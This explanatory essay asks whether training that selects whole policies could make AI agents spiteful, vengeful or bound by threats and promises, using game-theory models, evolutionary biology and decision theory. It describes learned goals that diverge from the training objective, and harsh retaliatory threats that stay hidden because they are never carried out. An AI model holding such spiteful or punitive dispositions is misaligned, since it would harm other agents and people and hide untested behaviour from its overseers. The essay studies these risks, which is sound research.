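# Can training that selects whole policies make AI agents vengeful or bound by their commitments?

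## What do spite, commitment and selection over whole policies mean?

Someone who takes revenge gives up time, money or safety without undoing the original harm. Keeping a promise after the other side has delivered is a similar loss. Economists and evolutionary biologists explain both behaviours partly by reputation. People act differently towards someone they expect to retaliate or repay, so a disposition to do so can benefit the person who has it, even though each resulting act is a loss. AI developers also shape behaviour by rewarding results, which raises the question of whether their training could produce agents with the same dispositions.

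In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split 10 dollars. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and after a rejection both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 2 dollars therefore costs the responder 2 dollars and brings nothing back in that game. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) show in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that if both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers nothing or the smallest coin available. But if proposers know in advance that the responder rejects anything below 5 dollars, a proposer who wants money offers 5, because keeping 5 is better than keeping nothing. The responder then gets 5 dollars without having to reject an offer.

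Taken as a single act, rejecting an offer of 2 dollars costs the responder 2 dollars. But when proposers know the responder's rule, "reject anything below 5 dollars" earns 5 dollars a game, compared with perhaps 1 dollar for "accept anything". This advantage depends on observability, the chance that others know or correctly predict an agent's policy before they act. If proposers know nothing about the responder and offer everyone 2 dollars, the first rule earns nothing and the second earns 2 dollars.

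### Scoring acts and scoring policies

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every possible situation, including those that never arise. The tough responder's policy includes refusing 2 dollars even if nobody ever offers 2. An episode is one self-contained run of a task or game, after which the agent receives a score. The designer chooses how long an episode is, so it might be a single split of 10 dollars or a hundred splits with the same partners. In modern AI the agent is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training is an automatic procedure that changes those numbers to increase the agent's scores.

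Training and evolution are both forms of outer optimization, meaning processes that change or select agents from outside by their results. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a pattern in which a slow outer test, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success, trains a faster process inside it. For example, a firm's managers make decisions every week, and bankruptcy eventually removes firms with bad ways of making decisions.

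Outer optimization can eliminate the tough responder or keep it, depending on whether it works on single acts or whole policies. Act-level optimization chooses or reinforces each act by its own consequences and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Rejecting an offer yields 0 dollars and accepting it yields 2, so rejection becomes rarer until, after enough low offers, the responder accepts anything. Policy-level selection scores the whole policy, including how others react to the agent having it. When proposers can find out whether a responder is tough or soft, the tough one earns 5 dollars and the soft one earns 1, so selection keeps the tough one.

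Adding up the score over a whole episode is not enough for policy-level selection in this sense. If the proposers never learn or predict the responder's policy, the tough responder gains nothing from reputation and still loses.

### What training rewards and what the agent wants

The tough responder that selection has kept may not want a reputation, or want proposers to lose money, or want anything at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose that shaped a system from any goal the system pursues. In its example, a designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap pursues no goal.

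Some trained systems may be different, because they search through possible plans for those that do well by a standard represented inside them. This standard is the learned objective, and the standard that training uses is the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call them the mesa-objective and the base objective. Programmers specify the training objective, but the learned objective is whatever training happened to find that produced good scores.

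The goal an agent is trained on and the goal it pursues can lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent heads for the doors and the second for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues also draw a looser comparison with evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people who decide not to have children are pursuing goals of their own.

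The tough responder's motive is ambiguous in the same way. It might want money and correctly calculate that its reputation brings money, it might want stingy proposers to lose, or it might simply stick to its rule. As long as every proposer knows the policy and offers 5 dollars, responders with any of these motives earn the same score.

Training may also fail to limit how harsh the threat is. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a "grim trigger", a policy of cooperating until the other side defects once and punishing from then on. If training settles into cooperation sustained by such threats, no agent carries one out, so none loses score because it punished too harshly.

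### Four motives behind one rejection

Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for the sake of doing so. Vengefulness is spite towards those the agent sees as wrongdoers, while generalized spite does not depend on wrongdoing. Deterrent punishment does not count as spite under this definition, because the punisher harms a wrongdoer only as a means to better behaviour later.

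Dislike of having less than others can also look like spite. Fehr and Schmidt give it a formula. For two players, the value that player *i* puts on an outcome is

U = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other's. The number α measures how much it hurts to be behind, and β how much it hurts to be ahead. They assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. Accepting 2 dollars out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α, and rejecting is worth 0, so anyone with α above one third rejects. Someone with α = 4 rejects every offer below about 4.44 dollars. The same person accepts an even split, which involves no inequality at all.

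Generalized spite produces the same pattern. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) measured spite as a negative weight on another person's payoff, and found a negative weight in a third of the people who made choices in the study. If the weight is minus one half, an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 is worth 2 − 4 = −2 to the responder, who rejects it. An even split is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the responder accepts. According to the study, some of what it measured may be strategy, since punishing a stranger can benefit someone who expects to meet that stranger again.

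An ultimatum game alone therefore cannot identify the motive, but the trust game experiment in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) can. In a trust game, a player hands money to a trustee, the experimenters multiply it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Here the trustee could return nothing, a quarter or a half. The player could then pay 0.10 Swiss francs for every 0.20 removed from the trustee's earnings.

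Two variations separate the motives. In some rounds, the trustee lost money but never learned of the punishment, so the punishment could not deter. In others, a computer chose how much went back, so the trustee had done nothing wrong. The table shows the choice each motive would lead to if it were strong enough to justify the price. The last column adds a case that distinguishes generalized spite from dislike of having less than someone else.

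| Motive | Trustee returned nothing and will learn of the punishment | Trustee returned nothing and will never learn | Computer returned nothing | Target did no wrong and has less than the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent punishment | Punish | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Vengefulness | Punish | Punish | Refrain | Refrain |
| Dislike of having less | Punish | Punish | Punish | Refrain |
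| Generalized spite | Punish | Punish | Punish | Punish |

People mix these motives, and experimenters disagree about how much each one matters. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, found that people punished cheats only when the cheating left the victim worse off than the cheat. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, argued that earlier experiments had not separated inequality from harm. In his experiment, people did not reliably punish inequality that arose without harming anyone.

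Much of the other evidence on punishment comes from the public goods game, in which each contribution helps everyone but returns less to the contributor than they put in. Suppose four players get 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group receives 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, but the contributor loses 0.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

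Many versions add a second stage, in which players see the contributions and may pay to fine one another, say 1 token to remove 3. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) points out that a fine larger than its price also improves the punisher's position relative to the target, so competition is another possible motive. Some players fine people who contributed as much as they did or more, which is called antisocial punishment. A free rider with 44 tokens who fines a contributor with 24 cannot be doing so because they dislike having less. Either generalized spite or retaliation for an earlier fine would explain it.

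### The biologist's definition

Biologists define spite by its effects. A behaviour is spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020, *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*). Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for natural selection to favour a social behaviour, is −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is the genetic relatedness between them. Spite has a positive C and a negative B, so selection can favour it only if R is negative. That requires the actor to harm individuals less related to it than those who gain from the reduced competition. Harm that raises the actor's own lifetime fitness is selfish. Patel and colleagues therefore reclassify "super-territories", which are larger than the animals holding them need,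 from spiteful to selfish, because the holders' offspring gain from the weaker competition.

A responder might refuse 2 dollars purely out of anger and, because of the reputation this creates, receive offers of 5 for years afterwards. If money stands in for fitness, a biologist would call the refusal selfish, while Macé and colleagues would call it spiteful because the responder wanted the proposer to lose. A biologist would also call a microbe spiteful if it died releasing a poison that killed unrelated neighbours and so benefited its kin, but Macé and colleagues would not, because a microbe has no motives.

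In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) let people secretly harm strangers without losing anything themselves. Those who did so were spiteful by the motivational definition but not by the biological one, which requires that the actor also be harmed.

The motivational definition is more useful for trained agents. Training that selects each agent on its own score does not favour behaviour that lowers that score overall, but it may well keep a motive that sometimes lowers the score if the motive raises it overall.

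Even researchers who define spite by motive apply the label differently. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, found that chimpanzees knocked food away from a thief but not from a neighbour who was merely better off. They distinguish vengefulness from spite, whereas Macé and colleagues count it as a kind of spite. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, read the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment. They reserve "spite" for the behaviour of capuchin monkeys, which were equally likely to remove a partner's food regardless of how the partner had come to have more. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the capuchins could simply dislike having less.

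### Threats and promises

A commitment disposition is a standing tendency to carry out a threat or promise even when doing so is no longer in the agent's interest. *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) treats both as conditional moves. A threat is a pledge to make the other side worse off if it does not comply, and a promise is a pledge to make it better off if it does.

In a trust game that triples whatever a partner hands over, a partner gives 5 dollars and the trustee, who has promised to return half, receives 15. Keeping the promise then costs the trustee 7.50. But a trustee known to keep promises still ends up with 7.50, while one known to break them receives nothing. As with the refusal of 2 dollars, the policy makes money even though the act loses it, because others expect the agent to follow the policy.

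Some situations need both a threat and a promise. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes twenty men held up by a robber with a gun and six bullets. They can defeat him without loss if they visibly commit to overpowering him, however many of them he shoots, and also commit to sparing his life once they have him. Without the promise, he has little reason to surrender.

*Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* notes that a successful threat is never carried out, while a successful promise has to be. Ordinary dealings therefore give plenty of evidence about who keeps promises, but much less about who would carry out a threat.

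People often bind themselves by outside means. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, imagines a car buyer who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he explains a company's "right to be sued" as the power to make promises that others will believe. A disposition can also bind a person from within. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites a 1987 model by the economist Robert Frank in which a conscience is the commitment device, and others can guess who has one from imperfect signals of trustworthiness.

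### Can spite be strategic and still be spite?

Macé and colleagues list commitment among the reasons training might select for spite, because others may give way to an agent they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. A commenter on their post objected that this contradicts their definition of spite as something the agent wants for its own sake, since spite that serves as a commitment device is a means to an end.

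A preference can survive selection because it brings a strategic advantage, even if the agent never considers that advantage. Macé and colleagues point to indirect evolutionary game theory, a family of models in which agents pursue their own preferences and selection acts on those preferences according to the fitness they bring. Pinker makes the same point about moral emotions. Sympathy and gratitude helped people's ancestors, but people don't feel them in the hope of gaining something. He adds that sincere emotions work best once others become good at detecting faked ones. The commenter accepted this explanation after reading the note on these models.

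The objection does hold for a responder that rejects 2 dollars only because it calculates that its reputation is worth more. This is deterrent punishment, and the responder would take the money in a last game that nobody else would hear about, whereas a vengeful responder would still refuse.

An agent can also refuse because it holds to its policy. Such an agent is neither calculating nor spiteful, and is indifferent to what the proposer loses. Changing one rule of the game would distinguish it from a spiteful agent. If a rejection cost the responder the 2 dollars but let the proposer keep the 8, a spiteful responder would take the money, because refusing would no longer hurt the proposer, while a responder bound by its policy would still refuse.

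## When does a policy of paying to punish beat one that never does?

A farmer wants his neighbour to keep cattle out of his wheat. He could threaten to sue, but a lawsuit would cost him more than the wheat is worth, and the neighbour can work that out. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells this example from the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions can make such a threat believable. If the neighbour expects the farmer to lose his temper and sue at a loss, he keeps his cattle out and the farmer never has to sue.

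Schelling had worked out the strategic half of this argument by 1960. A threat works only if the other side believes it, so people can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Jack Hirshleifer's 1987 essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* and Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) proposed that emotions take that freedom away. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's view that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when they would be better off letting the matter go. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the idea through game theory, evolutionary biology and psychological experiments. Economists are still developing it. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory in which spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, even where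 standard analyses predict no effect.

In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) distinguishes affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are responses to what someone has just done. Vengefulness is a passion in this sense, while generalized spite is closer to an affection. Hirshleifer argues that either can survive competition with self-interested players only if it leaves the emotional person materially better off, not just feeling better.

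### A model of deterrence

A small model shows when vengefulness meets that condition. Each victim meets one attacker. The victim loses L if attacked and a further c if it retaliates. Retaliation makes the attacker lose more than it gained from the attack. With probability p, the attacker sees the victim's policy before deciding whether to attack. If it doesn't see the policy, it attacks.

A victim who never retaliates suffers an attack every time, because an attacker who sees the policy has nothing to fear. That victim loses L. A retaliator escapes whenever the attacker sees the policy and otherwise loses both L and c, which makes an expected loss of (1 − p)(L + c). Retaliating is the better policy when

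(1 − p)(L + c) < L

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling L gives c < p(L + c), or

p > c / (L + c)

With L = 6 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/8, or 1/4. At that visibility, a retaliator is attacked in three of every four encounters and loses 8 each time. Its average loss is 6 per encounter, the same as for a victim who never retaliates.

Some attackers attack whatever they see, out of desperation or because they are committed to it themselves. If they make up a share q of all attackers, the chance that the policy prevents an attack falls from p to (1 − q)p. The same algebra then gives

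(1 − q)p > c / (L + c)

With q = 0.2, p must exceed 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. If more than three quarters of attackers are of this kind, retaliation loses even when everyone expects it. The table gives the average loss per encounter for L = 6 and c = 2.

| Chance that the attacker sees the policy | Never retaliate | Retaliate, every attacker deterrable | Retaliate, one attacker in five undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|
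| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The result holds only if the attacker loses more from retaliation than they gain from the attack. If a thief gains 5 from a theft and loses 4 to the owner's revenge, the thief will steal even knowing the policy, and the owner will take a further loss by retaliating without deterring anyone. The threshold also rises with the victim's loss from retaliating. It is 1/2 if that loss equals the loss from the attack, and 0.9 if it is nine times as large. Very damaging revenge is therefore worthwhile only for people whose readiness to retaliate is almost always recognized.

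The result changes if uninformed attackers don't always attack. Suppose they know how common retaliators are, and suppose an attack gains them 3 while retaliation reduces their payoff by 9. Once more than a third of victims retaliate, attacking a victim whose policy they can't see loses on average. Uninformed attackers then hold back, which also protects victims who never retaliate. Those victims are still attacked when an attacker sees that they won't retaliate, while retaliators are attacked only by undeterrable attackers and lose an extra c each time. Retaliators now do better when (1 − q)pL > qc, which means p above 1/12 with the numbers used so far. A retaliatory policy can therefore need a visibility of 0.3125 to spread while it is rare, but much less to persist once it is common.

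### Selecting preferences by what they bring in

The model compares policies directly. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari (1992) pioneered, selection instead acts on preferences through the material payoffs they bring.

If an attack costs the victim 6 and retaliating costs another 2, a victim who gets satisfaction worth 3 from hurting the attacker will retaliate. Selection depends only on the money lost, which is 8. But if attackers recognise this preference beforehand and stay away, the person who has it loses nothing, while someone who wants only money is attacked and loses 6. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applies this reasoning to people who return harm for harm when it is too late to prevent the damage. He shows that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate can have more reproductive success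 than those without one.

Researchers have since used the approach to explain altruism, spite and reciprocity, and most of their explanations work through commitment. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, report that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed such results to be generic, meaning they don't depend on a cleverly chosen game. But nearly all of these models assume that people can at least partly observe each other's preferences.

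### When nobody can see what anyone wants

When p is zero in the deterrence model, a retaliator loses 8 and a non-retaliator loses 6. Even when retaliators are common enough to deter uninformed attackers, they gain nothing over non-retaliators, and they lose more whenever they meet an attacker who can't be deterred. Retaliators therefore become rarer until attackers gain from attacking strangers again.

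Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) established the general version, letting every possible preference compete and varying the probability that players observe each other's preferences. When players never observe them, behaviour that maximises one's own material payoff is robust. A newcomer who takes the action with the highest payoff gets the same response as everyone else, because nobody can tell that the newcomer is different. When players always observe each other's preferences, the only outcomes that survive are efficient ones, meaning those that give players the highest payoff they can reach together. Otherwise, newcomers can behave like everyone else towards the existing population and cooperate among themselves, which game theorists call a secret handshake.

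In a simulation in *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015), spiteful players died out, and so did altruists. Several types of player played thousands of random two-player games without observing each other. The spiteful, or competitive, types valued their own payoff minus the other player's. The best-informed version averaged 6.30 points against players who maximised their own expected payoff, while those players averaged 6.63 against each other.

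Attackers and victims often come from different populations, such as burglars and householders, and this changes the results. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the analysis of Dekel and colleagues to players with fixed roles. They prove that in a two-player game, an outcome is stable at every degree of observability if it is a strict Nash equilibrium (each side would lose by changing its own choice alone) and Pareto-efficient (no alternative helps one side without hurting the other).

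An attack on a victim who never retaliates has both properties. The victim would lose c by retaliating, and the attacker cannot do better than an attack that goes unpunished. Tu and Juang's theorem therefore allows a stable population of submissive victims even where everyone's preferences are visible. This seems to contradict the threshold of 1/4, but the deterrence model gives attackers fixed, money-seeking preferences, whereas Tu and Juang let attackers' preferences evolve too. If attackers have come to want to attack whatever the consequences, q in the deterrence model has risen to 1, and the first few vengeful victims deter nobody.

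Observability can be low because players rarely see each other's preferences or because what they see is unclear. In Tu and Juang's model, a player sees the other's preferences either perfectly or not at all. Even a tiny chance of seeing them can then destabilise mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Mutants who cooperate when they recognise each other can earn more on average than the defectors around them, even though a cooperating mutant sometimes meets a partner who saw nothing and defects. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, including mutual defection, however often players receive the signal. A would-be avenger is better off if one attacker in three learns its preferences for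 certain than if every attacker gets a faint hint, since an attacker with only a faint hint still attacks.

### Bluffers, partners and second meetings

If a visible temper keeps attackers away, looking bad-tempered without being so is better still. Suppose victims who never retaliate can bluff successfully with probability m. Their expected loss falls to (1 − m)L, and retaliators do better only when

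p > (c + mL) / (L + c)

If bluffs work 40 per cent of the time, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.55. If attackers cannot tell bluffers from avengers, m equals p and avengers always do worse, because both groups suffer equally many attacks but only avengers bear the losses from retaliating. Robson and Samuelson (2011) expect a cycle in which successful signals attract mimics, the mimics make those signals unreliable, and new signals replace them.

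Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Greater cognitive sophistication is costly, but in some encounters it lets agents deceive less sophisticated opponents about what they want and intend to do. In the remaining encounters, both sides see the truth. For games in which players can hold a cheat's payoff below the cooperative payoff, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. That effective cost is the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the chance that it fools the least sophisticated opponents. If the best available upgrade costs 1 and works half the time, the ratio is 2, so an efficient outcome survives if the gain from deviating is 1.5 but not if it is 3.

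So commitment doesn't require perfect lie detection. Friedman and Singh (2009), whom Heller and Mohlin cite, found that vengefulness can survive if observation is somewhat informative. Some evidence suggests people pick up such information. When van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) showed participants photographs of players taken before an ultimatum game, the participants guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer.

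Partner choice helps people who keep promises more than it helps people who carry out threats. An investor with two possible trustees picks the one who feels bound to pay the money back. A proposer who can choose between responders avoids the one who turns down low offers, so that responder may end up with no offers. Burglars also choose their targets, but a vengeful householder wants to be avoided, even if the burglar then goes to a neighbor's house.

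It can also make up for missing information. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), agents pick partners using public labels that need not reveal anyone's preferences. Parochial preferences still prevail. Agents with these preferences value only interactions with their own kind, and within those they maximise the joint payoff. They have no reason to stay with anyone else, so they keep re-matching until they are with their own kind. This favours loyalty and cooperation within a group, but does not particularly favour revenge.

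A visible promise to cooperate can hurt those who make it if they can't avoid exploiters. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. The restriction reassures conditional cooperators, but it also shows selfish people whom they can cheat. Selfish types earn more and spread, until demand for the restricted agent disappears. If users may refuse to deal with anyone whose agent lacks the restriction, there is an equilibrium in which conditional cooperators and selfish types both adopt it and earn the same, although other equilibria still favour selfish types.

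Assortment, the tendency of similar agents to meet each other, can favour punishers even when no one can see anyone else's preferences. Suppose a punisher gives up 2 to deter an attacker, which spares the next victim a loss of 6 but brings the punisher nothing. If the next victim is 40 percentage points more likely than chance to be a fellow punisher, punishers as a type gain 2.4 from each act, more than the 2 given up. According to Wang and Wu, Alger and Weibull (2013) show more generally that evolution favours people who give some weight to what would happen if their partner acted as they do, and that this weight equals the degree of assortment.

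Repeated play changes the calculation most, because retaliation reveals the policy. Suppose an attacker meets the same victim twice, and nobody can see the victim's policy in advance. A victim that retaliates the first time prevents the second attack and loses 8 in total, while one that never retaliates loses 12. But a purely calculating victim would also retaliate, because doing so reduces its total loss. Repetition therefore favours punishment, but not vengefulness over punishment meant to deter.

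### Threats that nobody carries out

In the bottom row of the table, the retaliator facing only deterrable attackers loses nothing, however much retaliating would have hurt it, because it never has to retaliate. Selection has removed the victims who never retaliate, but among retaliators it favors neither those who would have slapped the attacker nor those who would have burned down the attacker's house.

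When visibility is slightly imperfect, mild retaliators do only slightly better than harsh ones. If p is 0.99, a mild retaliator with c = 2 loses an average of 0.08 per encounter and a harsh one with c = 20 loses 0.26, while a victim who never retaliates loses 6. Selection therefore strongly favours both retaliators over submission, but only weakly favours mildness over harshness. A small side benefit of a harsh temper, or chance in a small population, could outweigh that weak preference.

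Grim trigger, a policy of retaliating permanently after a single defection, shows how much of a policy can go untested. Suppose two players play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each of them 3 points a round and mutual defection earns each 1. If neither player defects, a pair who would punish one defection forever earns 300 points each, the same as a pair who would forgive it after one round. If someone defects by mistake in round 10, the unforgiving pair defect for the last 90 rounds and earn 90 points each in those rounds instead of 270. Each player loses 180 points, but if this happens in one match out of 10,000, it lowers the average score by less than 0.02 points.

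The same holds for the choice of target. A policy might also punish the attacker's relatives, or bystanders who failed to help, and as long as the threat works, this part never affects a score. Selection does act on what triggers the retaliation, because a policy that takes revenge for everyday things, like arriving late, lowers its own score every day. But responses to rare provocations go uncorrected, and a population could carry very harsh ones for a long time without any sign of them in its behaviour.

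Weak selection can even help threats become established where nobody sees them in advance. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied the ultimatum game with players who make mistakes at a steady rate. A responder who rejects an almost worthless offer loses almost nothing, so selection removes such responders slowly. A proposer whose offer is rejected loses nearly the whole sum, so proposers quickly learn to offer more. This difference in speed can keep offers well above the minimum. It requires a fairly high rate of mistakes or mutations, though, because strong selection eventually removes even responders who lose only a little.

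### Punishing strangers

People sometimes punish strangers they don't expect to meet again, even when those strangers couldn't have known about their temper. Evolutionary researchers disagree about how this behaviour arose.

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) use competition between groups to explain why punishers survive. Suppose contributing to the group lowers a member's payoff by 10 and punishing a free rider lowers it by 5. A contributor is always 10 behind a free rider, however many others contribute. A punisher falls behind other contributors only when there is someone to punish, so the two do equally well when everyone contributes. When free riders are rare, selection within the group is too weak to remove punishers quickly. Even modest competition between groups can then keep them, because groups with punishers cooperate more. In the simulations, punishment sustained cooperation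 in much larger groups than competition between groups could alone. As in the deterrence model, this depends on threats that are rarely carried out, but the benefit goes to the group instead of the person who makes the threat.

Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) note that nobody can be sure of never meeting someone again. Their simulated agents received an unreliable cue about whether they would meet a partner again. An agent that mistakes a lasting relationship for a single encounter loses all the relationship's future benefits, while an agent that makes the opposite mistake loses one favour. Agents evolved to be generous even when the cue suggested that they would not meet the partner again. The study was about generosity, but the same arithmetic applies to punishment. If an unpunished attacker has a 5 per cent chance of returning and would then attack ten times, an agent that retaliates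 now loses 2 but prevents an expected loss of 3.

However, a victim can lose less by letting the first attack go and retaliating only if the attacker comes back. Jagau and van Veelen (2017) raise this kind of objection to the argument about generosity, noting that people could start out selfish and begin to cooperate once a relationship proved lasting. A victim who waits loses L + c, but only if the attacker returns. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the victim loses 0.4 on average by waiting and 2 by taking revenge immediately. Immediate revenge is better only if the chance of a return exceeds c/(L + c), which is again 1/4. Uncertainty about the future can therefore explain revenge on someone who may well come back. It explains revenge on someone who almost certainly won't less well, unless waiting itself does the victim harm, for example because onlookers take it for weakness.

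### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Evolution can produce people who retaliate at a loss, but that doesn't show whether they are right to do so. Once the attack has happened, deterrence has failed, and they lose c by retaliating and gain nothing.

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it was rational to form an intention to retaliate, because the intention was likely to prevent an attack, then it was also rational to act on it. He gave a more complicated answer ten years later in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which begins with two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and the other a week later. The first farmer will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will return it. But he is about to retire to Florida, so returning the help will be work that brings him no benefit. If he thinks it would be irrational to do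 that work, he cannot give a sincere assurance, so he harvests alone and does worse than if they had helped each other.

Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including help from others who trust it. His test for a commitment is whether keeping it leaves a person better off than never having made it. The farmer passes, since two shared harvests are better than none. So does a buyer who offers 100 dollars for an object worth more than that to him and then learns that 50 would have been enough, because he is still better off than without the deal. Gauthier applies the test even to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor pays a million dollars at midnight to anyone who then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the donor doesn't check whether anyone drinks it. Gauthier would drink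 it, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither.

Failed threats do not pass this test. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer without a usable lane. If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. Someone keeps a promise after receiving the benefit it was meant to secure, but has to carry out a threat only if the benefit never came. Gauthier accepts that, if this account is right, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

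The result depends on applying the test to one threat at a time. Gauthier also considers policies, which cover more than a single act. Over ten encounters with p = 0.9, a retaliator in the deterrence model expects to lose 8 in total, while someone who never retaliates expects to lose 60. After one failed threat, the retaliator can still say the whole policy has been worth having.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself disposed to do it. He imagines a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit thinks the man is rational to take the drug but still acts irrationally under its influence. He sees no contradiction in a theory of rationality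 that sometimes advises people to make themselves irrational. Gauthier thinks a theory that defeats its own aim in this way is worse than one that does not.

This dispute matters less for emotional commitment than it may seem. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximization, the idea that rational people hold to a plan even when they would gain by breaking it, which the article regards as thoroughly discredited. But an angry victim in Güth's kind of model wants to hurt the attacker, because selection has changed his preferences, so he punishes by ordinary maximising, without constraint.

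Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, favors carrying out the threat under certain conditions. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy by its expected results before knowing which situation it will be in, and then follows it. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent receives 1,000 dollars, but only if it would have paid after heads. The updateless agent pays after heads, even though it gets nothing in return at that point, because a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average before the flip.

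Under the theory, an agent in the deterrence model should retaliate exactly when its initial estimate of p exceeds c/(L + c), even though the attack shows that deterrence has failed. Such an agent differs from a vengeful one only in that it would spare an attacker if it could reliably establish afterwards that the attacker had no way of knowing its policy, since the threat could not have influenced the decision to attack. Attackers would then have a reason to stay ignorant or pretend to be, so an agent whose policy took this into account might also punish deliberate ignorance.

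This advice depends on the agent having accurate beliefs about its opponents. An agent that fixes its policy early gives up the chance to learn that its opponents are more stubborn than it thought. If two agents each expect the other to yield to whoever commits first, both have a motive to commit before learning anything about each other, which researchers call a commitment race. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, both may commit to driving straight and crash.

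## Does ranking agents against each other reward harm?

Deterrence works only if someone learns of a policy and holds back because of it. Selection can also favour harm that nobody foresees and that changes nobody's behaviour. This can happen under relative selection, which keeps agents for scoring higher than their rivals rather than for reaching a fixed standard. A pupil who spends an evening hiding library books from the others gains nothing if the school passes everyone who gets 50 marks, but might win a scholarship that goes only to the best pupil.

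Hamilton (1970), in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*, asked whether an animal would ever harm itself to harm another more, which he suggested calling spite. He thought small populations might favour it. If an animal's average genetic similarity to its population includes its similarity to itself, the other animals are on average slightly less similar to it than that, and the gap is larger in smaller populations. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached a similar result through game theory. In a finite population, a player with an evolutionarily stable strategy acts partly to lower its competitors' payoffs, and does so more as the population shrinks.

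### How many rivals make harm unprofitable?

Suppose selection compares each of N agents with the average of its N − 1 rivals. One agent pays c to take h from a single rival. Its own score falls by c and its rivals' average falls by h/(N − 1), so its lead over them changes by

h/(N − 1) − c

If an agent in a group of N gives up c points to take h points from one rival, its score relative to the average of the others changes by h/(N − 1) − c. Harming the rival helps the agent when this is positive. With c = 1 and h = 5, an agent in a group of 4 gains 5/3 − 1, or about 0.67. In a group of 10 it loses about 0.44, because the harm lowers the average of its nine rivals by only about 0.56. The two effects cancel at N = 1 + h/c, which is 6 here.

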